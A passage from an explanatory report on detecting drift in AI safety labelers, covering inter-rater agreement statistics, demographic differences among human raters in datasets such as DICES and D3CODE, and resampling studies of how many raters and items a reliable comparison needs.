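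Whether AC1 is the better choice is disputed. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites simulations in which AC1 often varied less from sample to sample than kappa did. The researchers who ran them recommend AC1 for small samples with rare labels. The paper also cites the statisticians Vach and Gerke, who warn that AC1 uses a different model of chance and so doesn't fix kappa's problems. In the audit, the same two people had an AC1 of 0.90 and a kappa of 0.66, so an AC1 from one project shouldn't be compared directly with a kappa from another.

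None of these measures reflects how lopsided the disagreements were, at 68 to 10. If they had split 39 to 39, each annotator would have marked 132 responses and there would be no gap in severity. Raw agreement, PABAK and AC1 would be unchanged, and kappa would be 0.662 instead of 0.664.

For a drift check, the important figure is the gap between the two annotators' counts. Suppose the AI judge becomes more lenient by one percentage point per generation, or about 10 responses in this audit. After five generations it would mark about 110 responses as harmful instead of 163. If the first annotator did the first check and the second annotator did the last, the judge would exceed the human count by 2 responses at the start and about 7 at the end, so five generations of drift would look like a change of half a point. If the judge had not drifted, the same change of annotator would make it appear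 to have become 5.5 points stricter.

The comparison depends on how common harm is. The judge marked only 3.66% of the project's 41,944 responses as harmful. A random sample of 1,050 would have contained about 38 such responses, but the audit contained 163, so the researchers presumably oversampled them. The first annotator agreed with 138 of those 163 harmful labels, and the second agreed with 94. Among the other 887 responses, the first marked 23 as harmful and the second marked 9. If those proportions held in the full collection, the first annotator would call about 5.6% of it harmful and the second about 3.1%.

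That gap is only 2.5 points, but slow drift would also move the total less. Losing the same fraction of harmful labels per generation would now change the total by about a quarter of a point, so the gap between two annotators would equal ten generations of drift instead of five.

The researchers also compared the judge's labels with each annotator's. The judge disagreed with the first annotator on 48 responses and with the second on 78, and the two annotators also disagreed with each other on 78. The researchers considered the overall agreement good enough to use the judge to label the whole collection. If they had hired only the second annotator, they would have found that the judge marked 60 more responses as harmful than that annotator did, and they might have rewritten its instructions.

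### What agreement inside one team leaves out

Raw agreement limits how far two raters can differ in severity. If they disagree on 7.4% of the items, as in the audit, their shares of harmful labels can differ by at most 7.4 points. Jiang and colleagues' experts split on 3.7% of the clips, so no two of them can differ by more than 3.7 points. The *SalamahBench* experts disagreed on 14.2% of the responses, so their severities could differ by anything from zero to 14.2 points.

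Some projects publish enough data for a reader to work out the gap between raters. In *MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026), two counselling experts judged 100 dialogues in which a chatbot plays a therapist. The paper compares each expert with an AI judge but does not report how well the experts agreed with each other. The comparison implies that, after each expert set aside some dialogues as neutral, the first called 82 of 91 harmful and the second 67 of 90, a gap of about 16 percentage points. The AI judge matched the first expert more often (86.8% against 80.0%), but kappa was lower for the first expert (0.33 against 0.39) because that expert called nearly everything harmful.

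Even when a developer knows the gap between two raters, it can infer very little about the next person it might hire. The gap in the audit corresponds to a severity SD of 3.9 points. With that SD and many items, a comparison of two new two-person panels would have a noise floor of about 11 points. But an SD estimated from two people is almost useless. If severities follow a bell curve, its 95% confidence interval runs from under 2 points to over 100. With three raters, the upper limit is still about six times the estimate, no matter how many items they label.

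These calculations assume that the next raters come from the same population, but small teams are seldom a random sample of any population a developer cares about. Ferrao and colleagues' students were about 20 to 25 years old and had all taken courses in language processing. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) had three of its own authors check an AI judge on 152 responses. They overturned 11.33% of the judge's "unsafe" labels and under 2% of its "safe" ones. This is useful evidence that the judge was stricter than those three people, but a newly recruited team might agree with the judge.

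Many datasets also contain far less double labeling than their agreement figures suggest. In *SalamahBench*, two experts both labeled 500 prompts, but only one of them labeled each of the remaining 10,254. A third person can settle disagreements on the shared prompts, but the labels on the rest directly reflect how strict a single expert is.

### The case for strict guidelines, and the objection

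A developer can try to make raters agree more often by giving them rules that settle some differences of opinion. Ferrao and colleagues first had all six students label the same 30 prompts, found which cases were unclear, and then finished the guidelines. Jiang and colleagues trained their experts to distinguish harmful conduct from the mere presence of a related object or topic, and told them not to guess what might happen after a clip ended.

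Consistent raters could make a drift check much more sensitive. The published votes of Jiang and colleagues' experts are compatible with a severity SD of at most 1.9 points. If newly trained experts varied no more than that, two fresh panels of three could detect a drift of about 4 points. With the SD of 15 points used earlier, the smallest drift such panels could detect would be about 34 points. A consistent team can also expose large errors quickly. The experts' majority vote labeled 76% of clips harmful, while three AI judges labeled 58%, 39% and 49% of the same clips harmful. Plausible differences in severity among those experts could not explain a shortfall of 17 points or more.

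It is hard to tell how much of the high agreement came from training, since the best-trained team also had the narrowest question. Shared definitions don't guarantee shared labels. Ferrao and colleagues had students label prompts from the WildGuardMix dataset using its harm categories, but hid the original labels, which they describe as the work of automated labelers. The students' labels differed from the originals on 27.5% of the prompts. They labeled 15.2% of the prompts harmful where the dataset said safe, and 12.3% safe where it said harmful, so the share labeled harmful rose by only about 3 points.

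The more serious objection is that guidelines raise agreement by narrowing whose judgment the labels reflect. If a rule classifies jokes about ethnic groups as harmless unless they call for violence, raters who find such jokes harmful still have to label them harmless, and their disagreement disappears from the data. The coefficient then measures how reliably raters apply the rule writer's definition of harm.

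Comparing an AI labeler with a human panel becomes circular when both work from the same text. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri wrote annotator guidelines that mirrored the instructions given to their AI judge, GPT-4o. The judge then agreed with the annotators almost as well (a kappa of 0.64) as the annotators agreed with each other (0.67). Some of that agreement must come from the shared definitions. If those definitions were too lenient, both would have been too lenient, and the comparison would have looked just as good.

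Labels with low agreement can still be useful. Ferrao and colleagues trained the same classifier twice on the same prompts, once with the original labels and once with the students'. On separate test data, the students' labels produced a slightly better classifier, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed harm and false alarms) of 0.811 against 0.800. A developer who discarded the student data because kappa was only 0.55 would have kept the labels that produced the slightly weaker classifier.

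Strict guidelines are still useful for detecting drift, provided that the developer keeps both the guidelines and the items fixed. Revising the guidelines between two checks can shift every rater's severity at once, as can changing the recruitment company. A panel trained on strict guidelines detects only drift away from those guidelines. To learn whether the labels have moved away from what people at large consider harmful, a developer needs raters who haven't been trained to agree.

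## Studies with large and diverse rater panels

Several research teams have asked hundreds or thousands of untrained people to rate the same material for safety or offensiveness, and have recorded demographic details such as the raters' age, ethnicity or country. Their data show how much the raters disagree, how much of the disagreement is associated with these details, and how the labels change when the mix of raters changes.

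### The DICES ratings

Much of the evidence comes from the *DICES Dataset*. Its creators, most of them at Google, drew its conversations from about 8,000 in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. Each conversation had at most five turns, and raters judged the chatbot's last reply.

The dataset has two parts. For DICES-990, 173 people in the US and India rated 990 conversations. Each person rated only some of them, and each conversation received 60 to 70 ratings. For DICES-350, 123 people in the US each rated all 350 conversations. The researchers aimed for equal numbers of people in 12 groups, formed by crossing three age groups with four ethnic groups. They later removed 19 people for careless work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label, which left 104.

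Raters in DICES-350 answered 16 questions about each conversation, covering harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political statements and breaches of the safety policy. A rater's judgment counted as "unsafe" if any answer was "yes", "unsure" if there was no "yes" but at least one "unsure", and "safe" otherwise. About 60% of the 36,400 judgments were "safe", 33% were "unsafe" and 6% were "unsure".

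Agreement in these panels was far lower than in the small trained teams, whose coefficients ranged from 0.55 to 0.93. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) gives an alpha of 0.24 for DICES-350 with all 123 raters, and 0.27 for a much larger set of toxicity ratings.

### Experts and crowds

Every conversation in DICES-350 also has a label from an in-house safety expert, verified by a pool of five experts. The expert label differed from the crowd's majority vote on 34% of the conversations, with only the expert saying "unsafe" on 30% and only the crowd saying it on 4%. If a developer used the crowd for one drift check and the experts for the next, the share of conversations labeled unsafe would rise by 26 percentage points without any change in the AI labeler.

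Part of this gap probably comes from the majority vote. If 45 of the 104 raters call a conversation unsafe, the crowd's label is still "safe". The experts may also notice policy violations that other people don't know about or don't mind, because they write the guidelines for safety raters.

Experts can also be more lenient than other raters. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, collected ratings of 1,000 AI-generated images, each shown with its prompt. Their dataset, DIVE, has ratings from 637 people in 30 groups, which combine two genders, three generations and five ethnicities. Each person rated about 50 images. Five raters with training in safety policy had already judged every image, and their majority called 24% unsafe. These policy raters passed many images that the diverse raters most often scored as harmful, especially images involving bias.

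The researchers chose the images in a way that exaggerates this result. Each image already had six labels, five from the policy raters and one from the person who submitted it, which was always "unsafe". The researchers gave first priority to images with three "unsafe" labels out of six. Only two of the five policy raters had called those images unsafe, so their majority vote was always "safe". The researchers gave second priority to images that only one policy rater had called unsafe. A random sample of images would probably have shown a smaller gap between the policy raters and everyone else.

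### Agreement within and between groups

If disagreement followed demographic lines, people in the same group would agree with each other more than with outsiders. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) tested this on DICES-350 in *GRASP*. They computed Krippendorff's alpha within each group, then a similar coefficient using only pairs of one group member and one outsider. The group's association index is the first number divided by the second. An index of 1 means that members agree with outsiders as much as with each other.

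A small group can have a high or low index by chance, so the researchers ran permutation tests. They kept the ratings unchanged but shuffled the demographic profiles among the raters, so that "Latine women", for example, became a random set of 12 people. They recomputed the index after each shuffle and counted how often the random group's index was as extreme as the real group's.

| Group | Raters | Agreement within group | Agreement with outsiders | Index |
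|---|---|---|---|---|
| All men | 47 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 1.07 |
| All women | 57 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.92 |
| Latine women | 12 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| White men | 9 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 1.26 |
| Black women | 16 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 1.13 |
| White women | 16 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 |

For groups defined by a single trait, such as generation or ethnicity, alpha was between 0.15 and 0.22. Neither age nor gender made a significant difference by itself. The combinations of ethnicity and gender in the table did, but after a correction for the number of tests, only the index for White men remained significant. Asian women agreed more with raters outside their group than with each other, so they differ in some way that the demographic data don't record.

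Latine women were the most cohesive group, but their alpha was only 0.24. A panel recruited only from this group would be slightly more consistent than one recruited from everyone, but much less consistent than a trained team.

Prabhakaran and colleagues attribute White men's cohesion to their preference for "safe", which they chose nearly three times as often as "unsafe", compared with a little under twice as often in the whole pool. Leaving out the "unsure" answers, White men called about 25% of the conversations unsafe and the pool about 35%. But only nine of the raters were White men. Given the severity SD of 18 points estimated earlier from DICES, the average of nine randomly chosen raters typically differs from the pool's average by 6 points, so a 10-point gap is weak evidence that White men in general are more lenient.

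Agreement is lower still in D3CODE, a dataset about offensive language (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024). Its 4,309 raters came from 21 countries in eight world regions. Each rated 40 English-language social media comments on a five-point scale, and at least three people from every region rated each of the 4,554 comments. Within regions, alpha ranged from 0.09 in the Sinosphere, the region around China, to 0.14 in North America, sub-Saharan Africa and Western Europe. Between regions, it ranged from 0.09 to 0.11.

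The researchers picked comments likely to divide people, which partly explains the low values. Half came from the middle of an older toxicity scale, where earlier raters had disagreed most, and another 40% mentioned a religion, gender or sexual orientation. Region still mattered more here than ethnicity did in DICES. Five of the eight regions had an index between 1.15 and 1.31, sub-Saharan Africa had 1.36, and all six results were significant.

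Davani and colleagues also asked participants about their moral values, such as loyalty, purity and respect for authority, and sorted the participants into six clusters by their answers. One cluster was more cohesive than any region, with an index of 1.46. Another had an index of 0.75, and the remaining four were close to 1. Shared values therefore predicted agreement for only some people.

### How much demographics explain

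Two groups of raters can agree equally well among themselves while one is much stricter, so an index of agreement does not show how much of the variation in severity comes from demographics. The multilevel analysis of DICES by Homan and colleagues models severity directly. It gives each rater and each conversation a separate baseline, then adds rater traits such as age, gender, ethnicity and education, alone and in combination.

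Younger raters were clearly more likely to call a conversation unsafe. Ethnicity and gender had little clear effect separately but a strong effect together. East Asian women called fewer conversations unsafe than East Asian men, while South Asian women called more unsafe than South Asian men. Differences between groups also depended on the content. As conversations went from benign to extreme, the estimated chance that a rater would say "unsafe" rose by 33 points for Indigenous raters, from 20% to 53%, but by only 11 points for White raters. Only ten raters were Indigenous, so the estimate for that group is uncertain, but the result suggests that changing the test items could change how far apart two groups appear.

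These effects leave most of the differences between raters unexplained. On the model's internal scale, the variance between raters was 0.71 without demographic information and 0.65 with all the traits and their combinations, a drop of about 8% that is well within the margin of error. With the traits but not their combinations, the estimate rose to 0.81. The comparison is rough because 44 raters did not report their ethnicity and were probably excluded from the demographic models.

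Saakyan and colleagues found a similar reduction in DICES-990, where accounting for demographics lowered the variance between raters by 7.4%. The reduction was 8.9% for DIVE and only 0.8% for D3CODE, which has no data on ethnicity. Their largest reduction in any dataset was 18%, from accounting for raters' cultural region in a study of stereotypes in images. Even an 18% reduction in variance would lower the noise floor by only a tenth.

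An 8% reduction makes little difference when comparing two people. If severity, the share of conversations a person calls unsafe, follows a bell curve with an SD of 18 points, two random people differ by about 20 points on average. Two people with the same age, gender, ethnicity and education still differ by more than 19 points on average.

The other large panels gave similar results. In DIVE, a randomly chosen woman gave an image a higher harm score than a randomly chosen man with probability 0.55, where 0.50 would mean no difference. The largest such probability between ethnic groups was 0.57, for Black and White raters, and the largest between generations was 0.503. All these differences were statistically significant, as even small differences tend to be with nearly 32,000 ratings.

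Psychological questionnaires help a little in explaining harm ratings. Li and colleagues measured their 100 raters' values, empathy and moral views as well as their demographics. Together these traits explained 2.3% of the total variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the model included combinations of traits. These percentages are small partly because most of the variation comes from some prompts being more harmful than others. People who had experienced more abuse online gave higher ratings, and people with more education gave lower ones.

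*Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) cites an analysis of eight other datasets in which age, gender, location, income, politics and education explained only a limited part of the differences between raters. In *Who and What?* (2026), a study of toxicity ratings, the only rater characteristics that predicted ratings in all three splits of the data were whether raters were fine with seeing the particular post and whether they wanted it removed. Both are so close to whether raters consider the post toxic that they reveal little about why raters differ.

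The wording of the question can shrink the differences between groups. The DIVE raters scored how harmful they found each image and how harmful other people would find it. The probability for women and men was 0.55 on the first question and 0.52 on the second, and for Black and White raters it was 0.57 and 0.53. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), another study of image safety, raters also agreed more about harm to others than about harm to themselves. A drift check that asked about other people might therefore be less sensitive to who is on the panel, but it would measure raters' guesses about public opinion rather than their own judgments.

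### When a change in the panel looks like drift

A change in the raters' demographics can still distort a drift check. In the DICES conversation about a "lynching tree", 70% of the Black raters said "unsafe", compared with 36% of the White raters. Suppose one panel is half Black and half White, and the next is 20% Black and 80% White. If raters in each group answer as before, the share who say "unsafe" falls from 53% to 43%, and the majority label changes from unsafe to not unsafe. An AI labeler that said "unsafe" both times would seem to have become too strict.

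That conversation is an extreme case, but changing the raters' country can have a large effect on a whole dataset. Saakyan and colleagues used an international survey of values to sort countries into four broad cultural groups, and looked for items that a majority of only one group would probably call unsafe. In DICES-990, which covers only the US and India, 107 of the 990 conversations were unsafe only to the Indian raters and 23 only to the American ones. If a developer used American raters for one check and Indian raters for the next, the share of conversations with an "unsafe" majority would rise by roughly 8 percentage points.

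A smaller change in the mix has a smaller effect. Let w₁ and w₂ be group A's share of the first and second panels, and let m_A and m_B be the average share of items that members of each group call harmful. The expected difference between the two panels is

(w₂ − w₁)(m_A − m_B)

If group A labels items harmful at a rate 8 percentage points higher than group B does, and group A's share of the panel rises from 50% to 80%, the panel's average rate rises by 2.4 percentage points.

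This fits with the finding that demographics explain little. When two equally large groups are 8 points apart, each is 4 points from the overall average, so the difference between them contributes a variance of 16. That is about 5% of the total variance, which is 324 when the SD is 18 points. But individual differences average out as a panel grows, and a difference in its make-up does not. Differences in individual severity alone produce a typical gap of nearly 6 points between two random panels of 20 people, which would hide a shift of 2.4 points. Between two panels of 1,000, the typical gap is 0.8 points, so the same shift would set off a false alarm. A developer who uses very large panels to detect small drift therefore has to control the mix of raters more carefully than one with small panels, for example through quotas and reweighting.

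The number of individual labels that depend on the mix of raters is harder to establish. Across most of the datasets that Saakyan and colleagues examined, about 10% of items were probably considered unsafe by exactly one cultural group. When they required stronger evidence, the figure fell to about 3%. Some groups had as few as three ratings for an item, so many of the weaker cases may be due to chance.

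Rastogi and colleagues simulated the same problem. For each image, they drew five ratings from one demographic group and five from everyone else, and checked whether only the group's average was above the threshold for "unsafe". They repeated this 100 times and kept the images for which it happened at least half the time. Of the 450 images in the bias category, Black, Latine and South Asian raters, each taken as a group, flagged 24 to 28 that raters outside the group passed. Women flagged 9 to 14 images in each category that men passed.

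The repetitions offer less protection against chance than they seem to. Each image had only about six ratings from each ethnic group, so each draw of five picked mostly the same people. If those six happened to be strict, all 100 repetitions would reflect it. Chance may also help explain why ethnicity appeared to matter more than gender, since each gender had more ratings per image, about 16. But it can't easily explain why White raters showed the opposite pattern, missing bias in 17 images that the other raters flagged.

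### When drift looks like no change

The opposite problem arises when an AI labeler moves from one group's view to another's. In one D3CODE comment, the writer calls the Roman Catholic Church disgusting and asks how many more decades it will need to "wise up". None of the eight raters from secular countries that value self-expression found the comment offensive, but all five from more traditional countries did. This is one of the clearest splits among thousands of comments, but a test set could contain many milder ones.

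Suppose a panel is half group A and half group B, and the test set has 100 jokes. Fifty of them offend 80% of group A and 20% of group B, and the other fifty do the reverse. The first labeler marks as harmful the jokes that offend group A. Its successor marks those that offend group B:

| | First labeler | Second labeler |
|---|---|---|
| Jokes labeled harmful | 50% | 50% |
| Agreement with the whole panel | 50% | 50% |
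| Agreement with group A | 80% | 20% |
| Agreement with group B | 20% | 80% |

Every label has changed, but the number of harmful labels and the agreement with the panel have stayed the same. A larger panel would still show 50% agreement, only more precisely. The developer can detect this drift by computing agreement separately for each group, whereas drift stays hidden on items where nobody knows which raters are on which side. The separate figures are noisier, with a noise floor about 1.4 times as high as the whole panel's if each group makes up half of it.

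Comparing a labeler's agreement with each group in the panel can reveal drift only if the developer groups raters by a characteristic that separates their views. The studies of DICES suggest that most disagreement is between people of the same age, gender and ethnicity. A labeler could therefore shift from the view of one set of raters to that of another with the same demographic mix, and the labeler's agreement with each demographic group would stay the same. The moral clusters in D3CODE show that values sometimes separate raters' views more sharply than geography does, but a developer would have to collect information about raters' values before the first check.

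A list of items on which groups seem to disagree is not enough to identify the right line either. Davani and colleagues list several comments that four regions called offensive by majority vote and the other four did not. With as few as three raters per region, such splits often happen by chance. If every rater in every region had a 50% chance of calling a comment offensive, eight independent regional votes would still split four to four 27% of the time.

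### Disagreement as error or as sincere difference

What these panels imply for drift depends partly on why raters disagree. One view is that each text has a correct label, which raters sometimes miss because they misread the text, misunderstand the question or get tired. Disagreement is then measurement error, and averaging more raters brings the result closer to the truth. The other view, which Li and colleagues take, is that people disagree because they hold different beliefs about harm, so disagreement is a signal to keep. A 60/40 split is then a fact about public opinion that averaging hides.

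Some of the disagreement is certainly error. The DICES researchers removed 19 of 123 raters, or 15%, and they probably didn't find every careless one. But the permutation tests show that part of the disagreement follows ethnicity or region, which error alone would not explain. The rest is ambiguous, because when two people with the same background disagree, one of them may have been careless, or both may mean what they say. The DICES researchers and Prabhakaran and colleagues both write that separating error from sincere disagreement needs more work. Having the same people rate the same items twice would help.

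Removing unreliable raters can bias a panel toward majority views. Homan and colleagues treated an unusually high rate of disagreement with other raters as one warning sign of unreliability. This flags people who click at random, but also people with sincere minority views. The researchers checked each flagged rater's answers by hand before excluding anyone, which reduces the risk of removing sincere raters but doesn't eliminate it.

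If raters disagree because some of them are wrong, drift means the AI labels are moving away from the correct ones. Experts are then a sensible reference because they make fewer mistakes, and the 30% of DICES conversations that only the expert called unsafe are probably cases the crowd missed. An AI labeler that stops agreeing with a 60% majority has probably become less accurate. If it changes its label on an item that splits raters 50/50, one of its two labels was wrong, but the panel can't show which.

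If raters disagree sincerely, an item may have no correct label. Experts are then one more group with its own standard, and the 30% measures how far the safety policy differs from what most of the crowd thinks. Drift in this case means a change in whose judgments the labels match, so a labeler that switches sides on a 50/50 item has drifted even though it agrees with as many people as before. A second panel that disagrees with the first because it includes people the first left out may be the better reference, but the developer still can't count the difference between the panels as a change in the labeler.

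The noise floor is the same in both cases because its formula depends on how much raters differ, not on why. But if people sincerely differ, a developer who reports that "the labels have become more lenient than people's judgments" should also say which people. In DICES-990, the same AI labels could be too strict for the American raters and too lenient for the Indian ones.

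## Resampling experiments on how many raters and items are needed

The formula for the noise floor depends on a simple model of how people rate. Researchers can also find out how many raters a comparison needs by resampling real ratings. They take a dataset in which many people judged each item, draw thousands of simulated panels from it, and check how large a panel must be to tell a good AI model from a slightly worse one. Most of these experiments come from researchers at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology, who wanted to compare AI models, a problem similar to detecting drift.

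### How the experiments work

Take the part of DICES in which 123 people rated the same 350 conversations. To test whether 50 conversations and 20 raters would be enough, a researcher can follow these steps:

1. Draw 50 conversations and 20 raters at random, allowing repeats. Their ratings are the human reference, G.
2. Keep the same conversations and draw another 20 raters. Their ratings stand in for model A, which judges just as people do.
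3. Draw 20 more raters for model B, then change a fraction ε of their ratings at random. If ε is 0.3, this changes 300 of the 1,000 ratings.
4. Score A and B against G, and subtract one score from the other.
5. Mix the ratings of A and B at random, split them into two new sets, and compute the difference again. Any difference is now due to chance.
6. Repeat the whole process 1,000 times.

The p-value is the probability that a chance difference is larger than a real one. Model A is better by design, so the p-value should approach zero as the panels grow. The researchers treat a combination of N and K as sufficient when the p-value is below 0.05. If the real and chance differences follow bell curves of equal width, a p-value of 0.05 means that a one-sided 5% test would detect the worse model about 75% of the time, which is close to the 80% power used for the noise floor.

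The result depends on how the researcher scores the models. Accuracy is the share of items on which the model's most common answer matches the panel's. Mean absolute error is the average difference between the share of the model's ratings that give an answer and the share of the panel's that do. If 70% of the panel's ratings of a conversation are "unsafe" and 60% of the model's are, the error for that conversation is 10 points, but it counts as a match when measuring accuracy.

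In a drift check, A would be the old labeler and B the new one. In the experiments, though, both "models" are sets of human ratings, one with noise added.

### From three raters to a thousand ratings

Before these experiments, Card and colleagues had examined the size of human evaluations in 117 comparisons from papers at a 2019 conference on language processing. In 69% of them, people rated 100 items or fewer, and the most common design had three ratings per item. In simulations based on the more variable of their rating datasets, three workers and 100 items were too few to detect a difference between systems smaller than 0.2 on a 0-to-1 scale. Even with less variable raters, detecting a difference of 0.05 took ten or more ratings for each of 100 items.

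Card and colleagues warn that significant results from small studies tend to exaggerate the true difference and sometimes reverse its sign. For example, if two fresh panels of 20 people rate the same 100 items, with the severity SD of 0.15 used earlier, their results must differ by at least 9.6 points to trigger the alarm. If the true drift is 2 points, every difference that triggers the alarm is at least 4.8 times the true drift, and about one in eight has the wrong sign.

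Wein, Homan and colleagues (2023) built the simulator with G, A and B in *Follow the leader(board) with confidence*. They generated artificial ratings for 1,000 items with five responses each, and tested how well researchers could estimate a p-value from a single test set. Methods that used all five responses generally came closer to the true p-value than methods that used only one.

Homan and colleagues then fitted the simulator to ratings of toxic and offensive posts in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* They varied the number of items (N) and the number of ratings per item (K). Five to ten ratings per item were too few for reliable significance tests with many common metrics. With 1,000 items, tests using mean absolute error required at least 25 ratings per item, or 25,000 in all.

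*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) reached a more encouraging result. The researchers simulated ratings in categories, such as "safe" and "unsafe", and looked for the best way to divide a fixed number of ratings between items and raters. For every dataset, at least one metric could separate the models with 1,000 ratings or fewer. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026), a summary of the work for Google Research, concludes that one, three or five raters per item are often too few, that more than ten are often necessary, and that about 1,000 ratings can be enough if researchers divide them well.

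The drop from 25,000 to 1,000 is partly due to the size of the disturbance the simulators had to detect. Homan and colleagues' main experiments used an ε of 0.05 or 0.1, while the main results in *Forest vs Tree* used 0.3. The two studies define the disturbance slightly differently, so these values aren't directly comparable, but in both a larger disturbance is easier to detect.

For D3CODE, the best result with 1,000 ratings came from 140 ratings per item, which leaves only seven comments. Seven comments may be enough to detect a model that gives random answers 30% of the time, but they can't cover the range of material that a harmlessness labeler has to judge.

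### Why the metric changes the answer

*Forest vs Tree* recommends using more items when the metric is accuracy and more raters per item when the metric compares the full spread of answers. The recommendations differ because of how random noise affects a majority vote.

Suppose 95% of people call a text harmless. Model A rates as people do, and model B does the same but replaces 30% of its ratings with coin flips, so about 82% of B's ratings are still "harmless". With one rating per item, A matches the panel about 90% of the time and B about 78%, a clear difference in accuracy. With 100 ratings per item, the majority rating is "harmless" for the panel, A and B, so the models' accuracy no longer differs. In one set of *Forest vs Tree* simulations with 2,500 ratings, A had the higher accuracy in 86% of runs with one rating per item, but in only 41% with 100. Many of the other 59% were presumably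 ties, since 100 ratings per item left only 25 items.

Models A and B are much easier to tell apart by their shares of "harmless" ratings when there are many raters. With 100 ratings, A's share on this text typically differs from the panel's by 2 or 3 points, while B's differs by about 14. On DICES, total variation, which adds up such differences across the labels, needed 500 ratings with 80 per item, while accuracy needed 1,000 with one per item.

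Homan and colleagues similarly found in their simulations that mean absolute error benefited more from extra raters than from extra items, while the reverse held for "wins", the number of items on which A is closer to the panel than B. Extra raters add little to wins because they can change the size of an error without changing which of the two is closer. For example, if B's error on an item is 0.12 and more raters change A's from 0.10 to 0.11, mean absolute error changes but A still wins.

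The best division also depends on whether a researcher wants to detect a difference or estimate its size. In *Forest vs Tree*, p-values for total variation usually fell as the number of ratings per item rose, sometimes up to 300. But the confidence intervals were narrowest at one to ten ratings per item, because they widened as the measured differences grew.

### Keeping track of each rater

Korn and Welty compare the choice to reviewing a restaurant. A thousand people can each try one meal, or 20 people can all try the same 50 meals. In a real restaurant, a fussy diner among the 20 would mark down all 50 meals. The *Forest vs Tree* simulator in effect draws 20 new diners for every meal, so a fussy diner marks down only one meal.

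Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, removed this simplification by resampling real ratings from DICES in two ways. In tracked resampling, they drew one set of raters and kept all their ratings of the chosen conversations. In anonymous resampling, they drew a new set of raters for each conversation. They tried nine budgets from 100 to 50,000 ratings, with up to 100 ratings per item. The table gives the smallest budget that reached significance and, in brackets, the number of ratings per item that gave the lowest p-value at that budget.

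| Metric | ε | Tracked raters | Anonymous raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.3 | 5,000 (K = 40) | 5,000 (K = 40) |
| Mean absolute error | 0.3 | 1,000 (K = 100) | 1,000 (K = 40) |
| F1 score | 0.3 | 2,500 (K = 40) | 2,500 (K = 40) |
| Accuracy | 0.2 | None up to 50,000 | 25,000 (K = 20) |
| Mean absolute error | 0.2 | 2,500 (K = 100) | 1,000 (K = 80) |
| F1 score | 0.2 | 50,000 (K = 100) | 5,000 (K = 1) |

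At ε = 0.3, the columns for tracked and anonymous raters show the same budgets but different p-values. For accuracy with 5,000 ratings, the p-value was 0.045 with tracked raters and 0.019 with anonymous ones. For mean absolute error with 1,000 ratings, it was 0.032 with tracked raters and 0.020 with anonymous ones. A researcher who ignored which rater gave each rating would be too confident in the result.

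The difference arises because raters vary in severity. With 5,000 ratings and 40 per item, the simulated panel rates 125 conversations. If severity has an SD of 18 points, as estimated earlier from DICES, the average severity of 40 tracked raters has an SD of nearly 3 points across panels. Anonymous resampling draws severity separately for each of the 5,000 ratings, which reduces that SD to a quarter of a point. Real panels don't get this reduction, because a strict rater is strict on all 125 conversations.

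The gap between the methods widens when the disturbance is smaller. At ε = 0.2, 25,000 ratings appear to be enough for accuracy with anonymous resampling, but no sufficient budget was found with tracked resampling. The limit of 100 raters is a likely reason. Once that limit is reached, a larger budget can only add items, which doesn't reduce the differences in severity between panels. For mean absolute error with tracked raters, the best K was 100 at both levels of ε, so larger panels might have done better.

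The accuracy results also differ from those in *Forest vs Tree*, where 1,000 ratings with K = 1 were enough for DICES. Tracking raters can't be the cause, because anonymous resampling also required 5,000 ratings with K = 40. *Forest vs Tree* generated ratings from fitted distributions instead of resampling real ratings, and it added noise differently. Only the comparison between the two columns isolates the effect of tracking raters.

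### Raters who judge a few items each

Many projects fall between these two extremes. In the Stanford toxicity dataset of 107,620 social media comments, the same few people rated all 20 comments in a batch, and other people rated the next batch. Pandita and colleagues resampled whole batches to preserve this pattern. At ε = 0.3, accuracy then required 2,500 ratings, compared with 500 under anonymous resampling, and mean absolute error required 1,000 instead of 500.

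For accuracy, the best number of ratings per comment was one, both under anonymous resampling and in batches of 20. Anonymous resampling treats 500 ratings as 500 separate draws of a person, whereas 2,500 ratings in batches of 20 come from only 125 draws. The batched design needs a larger budget partly because each person rates 20 comments.

### What happens with only five raters

Pandita and colleagues also cut DICES to five raters, kept all the conversations, and reran the experiment as if those raters' ratings were the whole dataset. The p-values then behaved much like those from the toxicity dataset, which also has five ratings per comment. The researchers suggest that the small number of raters may explain the resemblance.

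A small pool of raters can make people seem more united than they are. If 80% of people would call a conversation safe, five random raters will all call it safe about a third of the time. When that happens, resampling their ratings to simulate a panel of 100 gives 100 identical ratings, because the pool includes none of the 20% who would disagree. The conversation then looks easier to judge than it is.

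The same problem affects estimates of severity. On average, resampling five people understates the variance between raters by a fifth, and any particular five may be much more alike or much more different than the average sample of five. With 123 people, the average shortfall is under 1%. A developer who plans a drift check from a five-rater pilot may conclude that small panels are enough, mainly because the pilot was too small to show otherwise. The low budgets for the toxicity dataset may have the same weakness.

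### More items or more raters?

The advice to collect more items conflicts less than it seems to with the advice to collect more raters. The difference comes partly from the metric, as the majority-vote example shows, and otherwise depends on whether the same people rate every item.

*Forest vs Tree* finds that accuracy on toxicity ratings needs 2,500 ratings with one per item (K = 1). Its simulation treats these ratings as independent, as if 2,500 people had each judged one comment, so adding items also adds people. In a crossed panel, where every rater judges every item, K = 1 means a single person judges everything. Adding items then measures that person's opinion more precisely but gives no information about anyone else's.

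To measure drift in the share of harmful labels, a developer should therefore prioritize having more raters, because spreading the same number of ratings across more people lowers the noise floor. The items still have to cover the kinds of harm that matter, which is a separate requirement from reducing the effect of rater severity.

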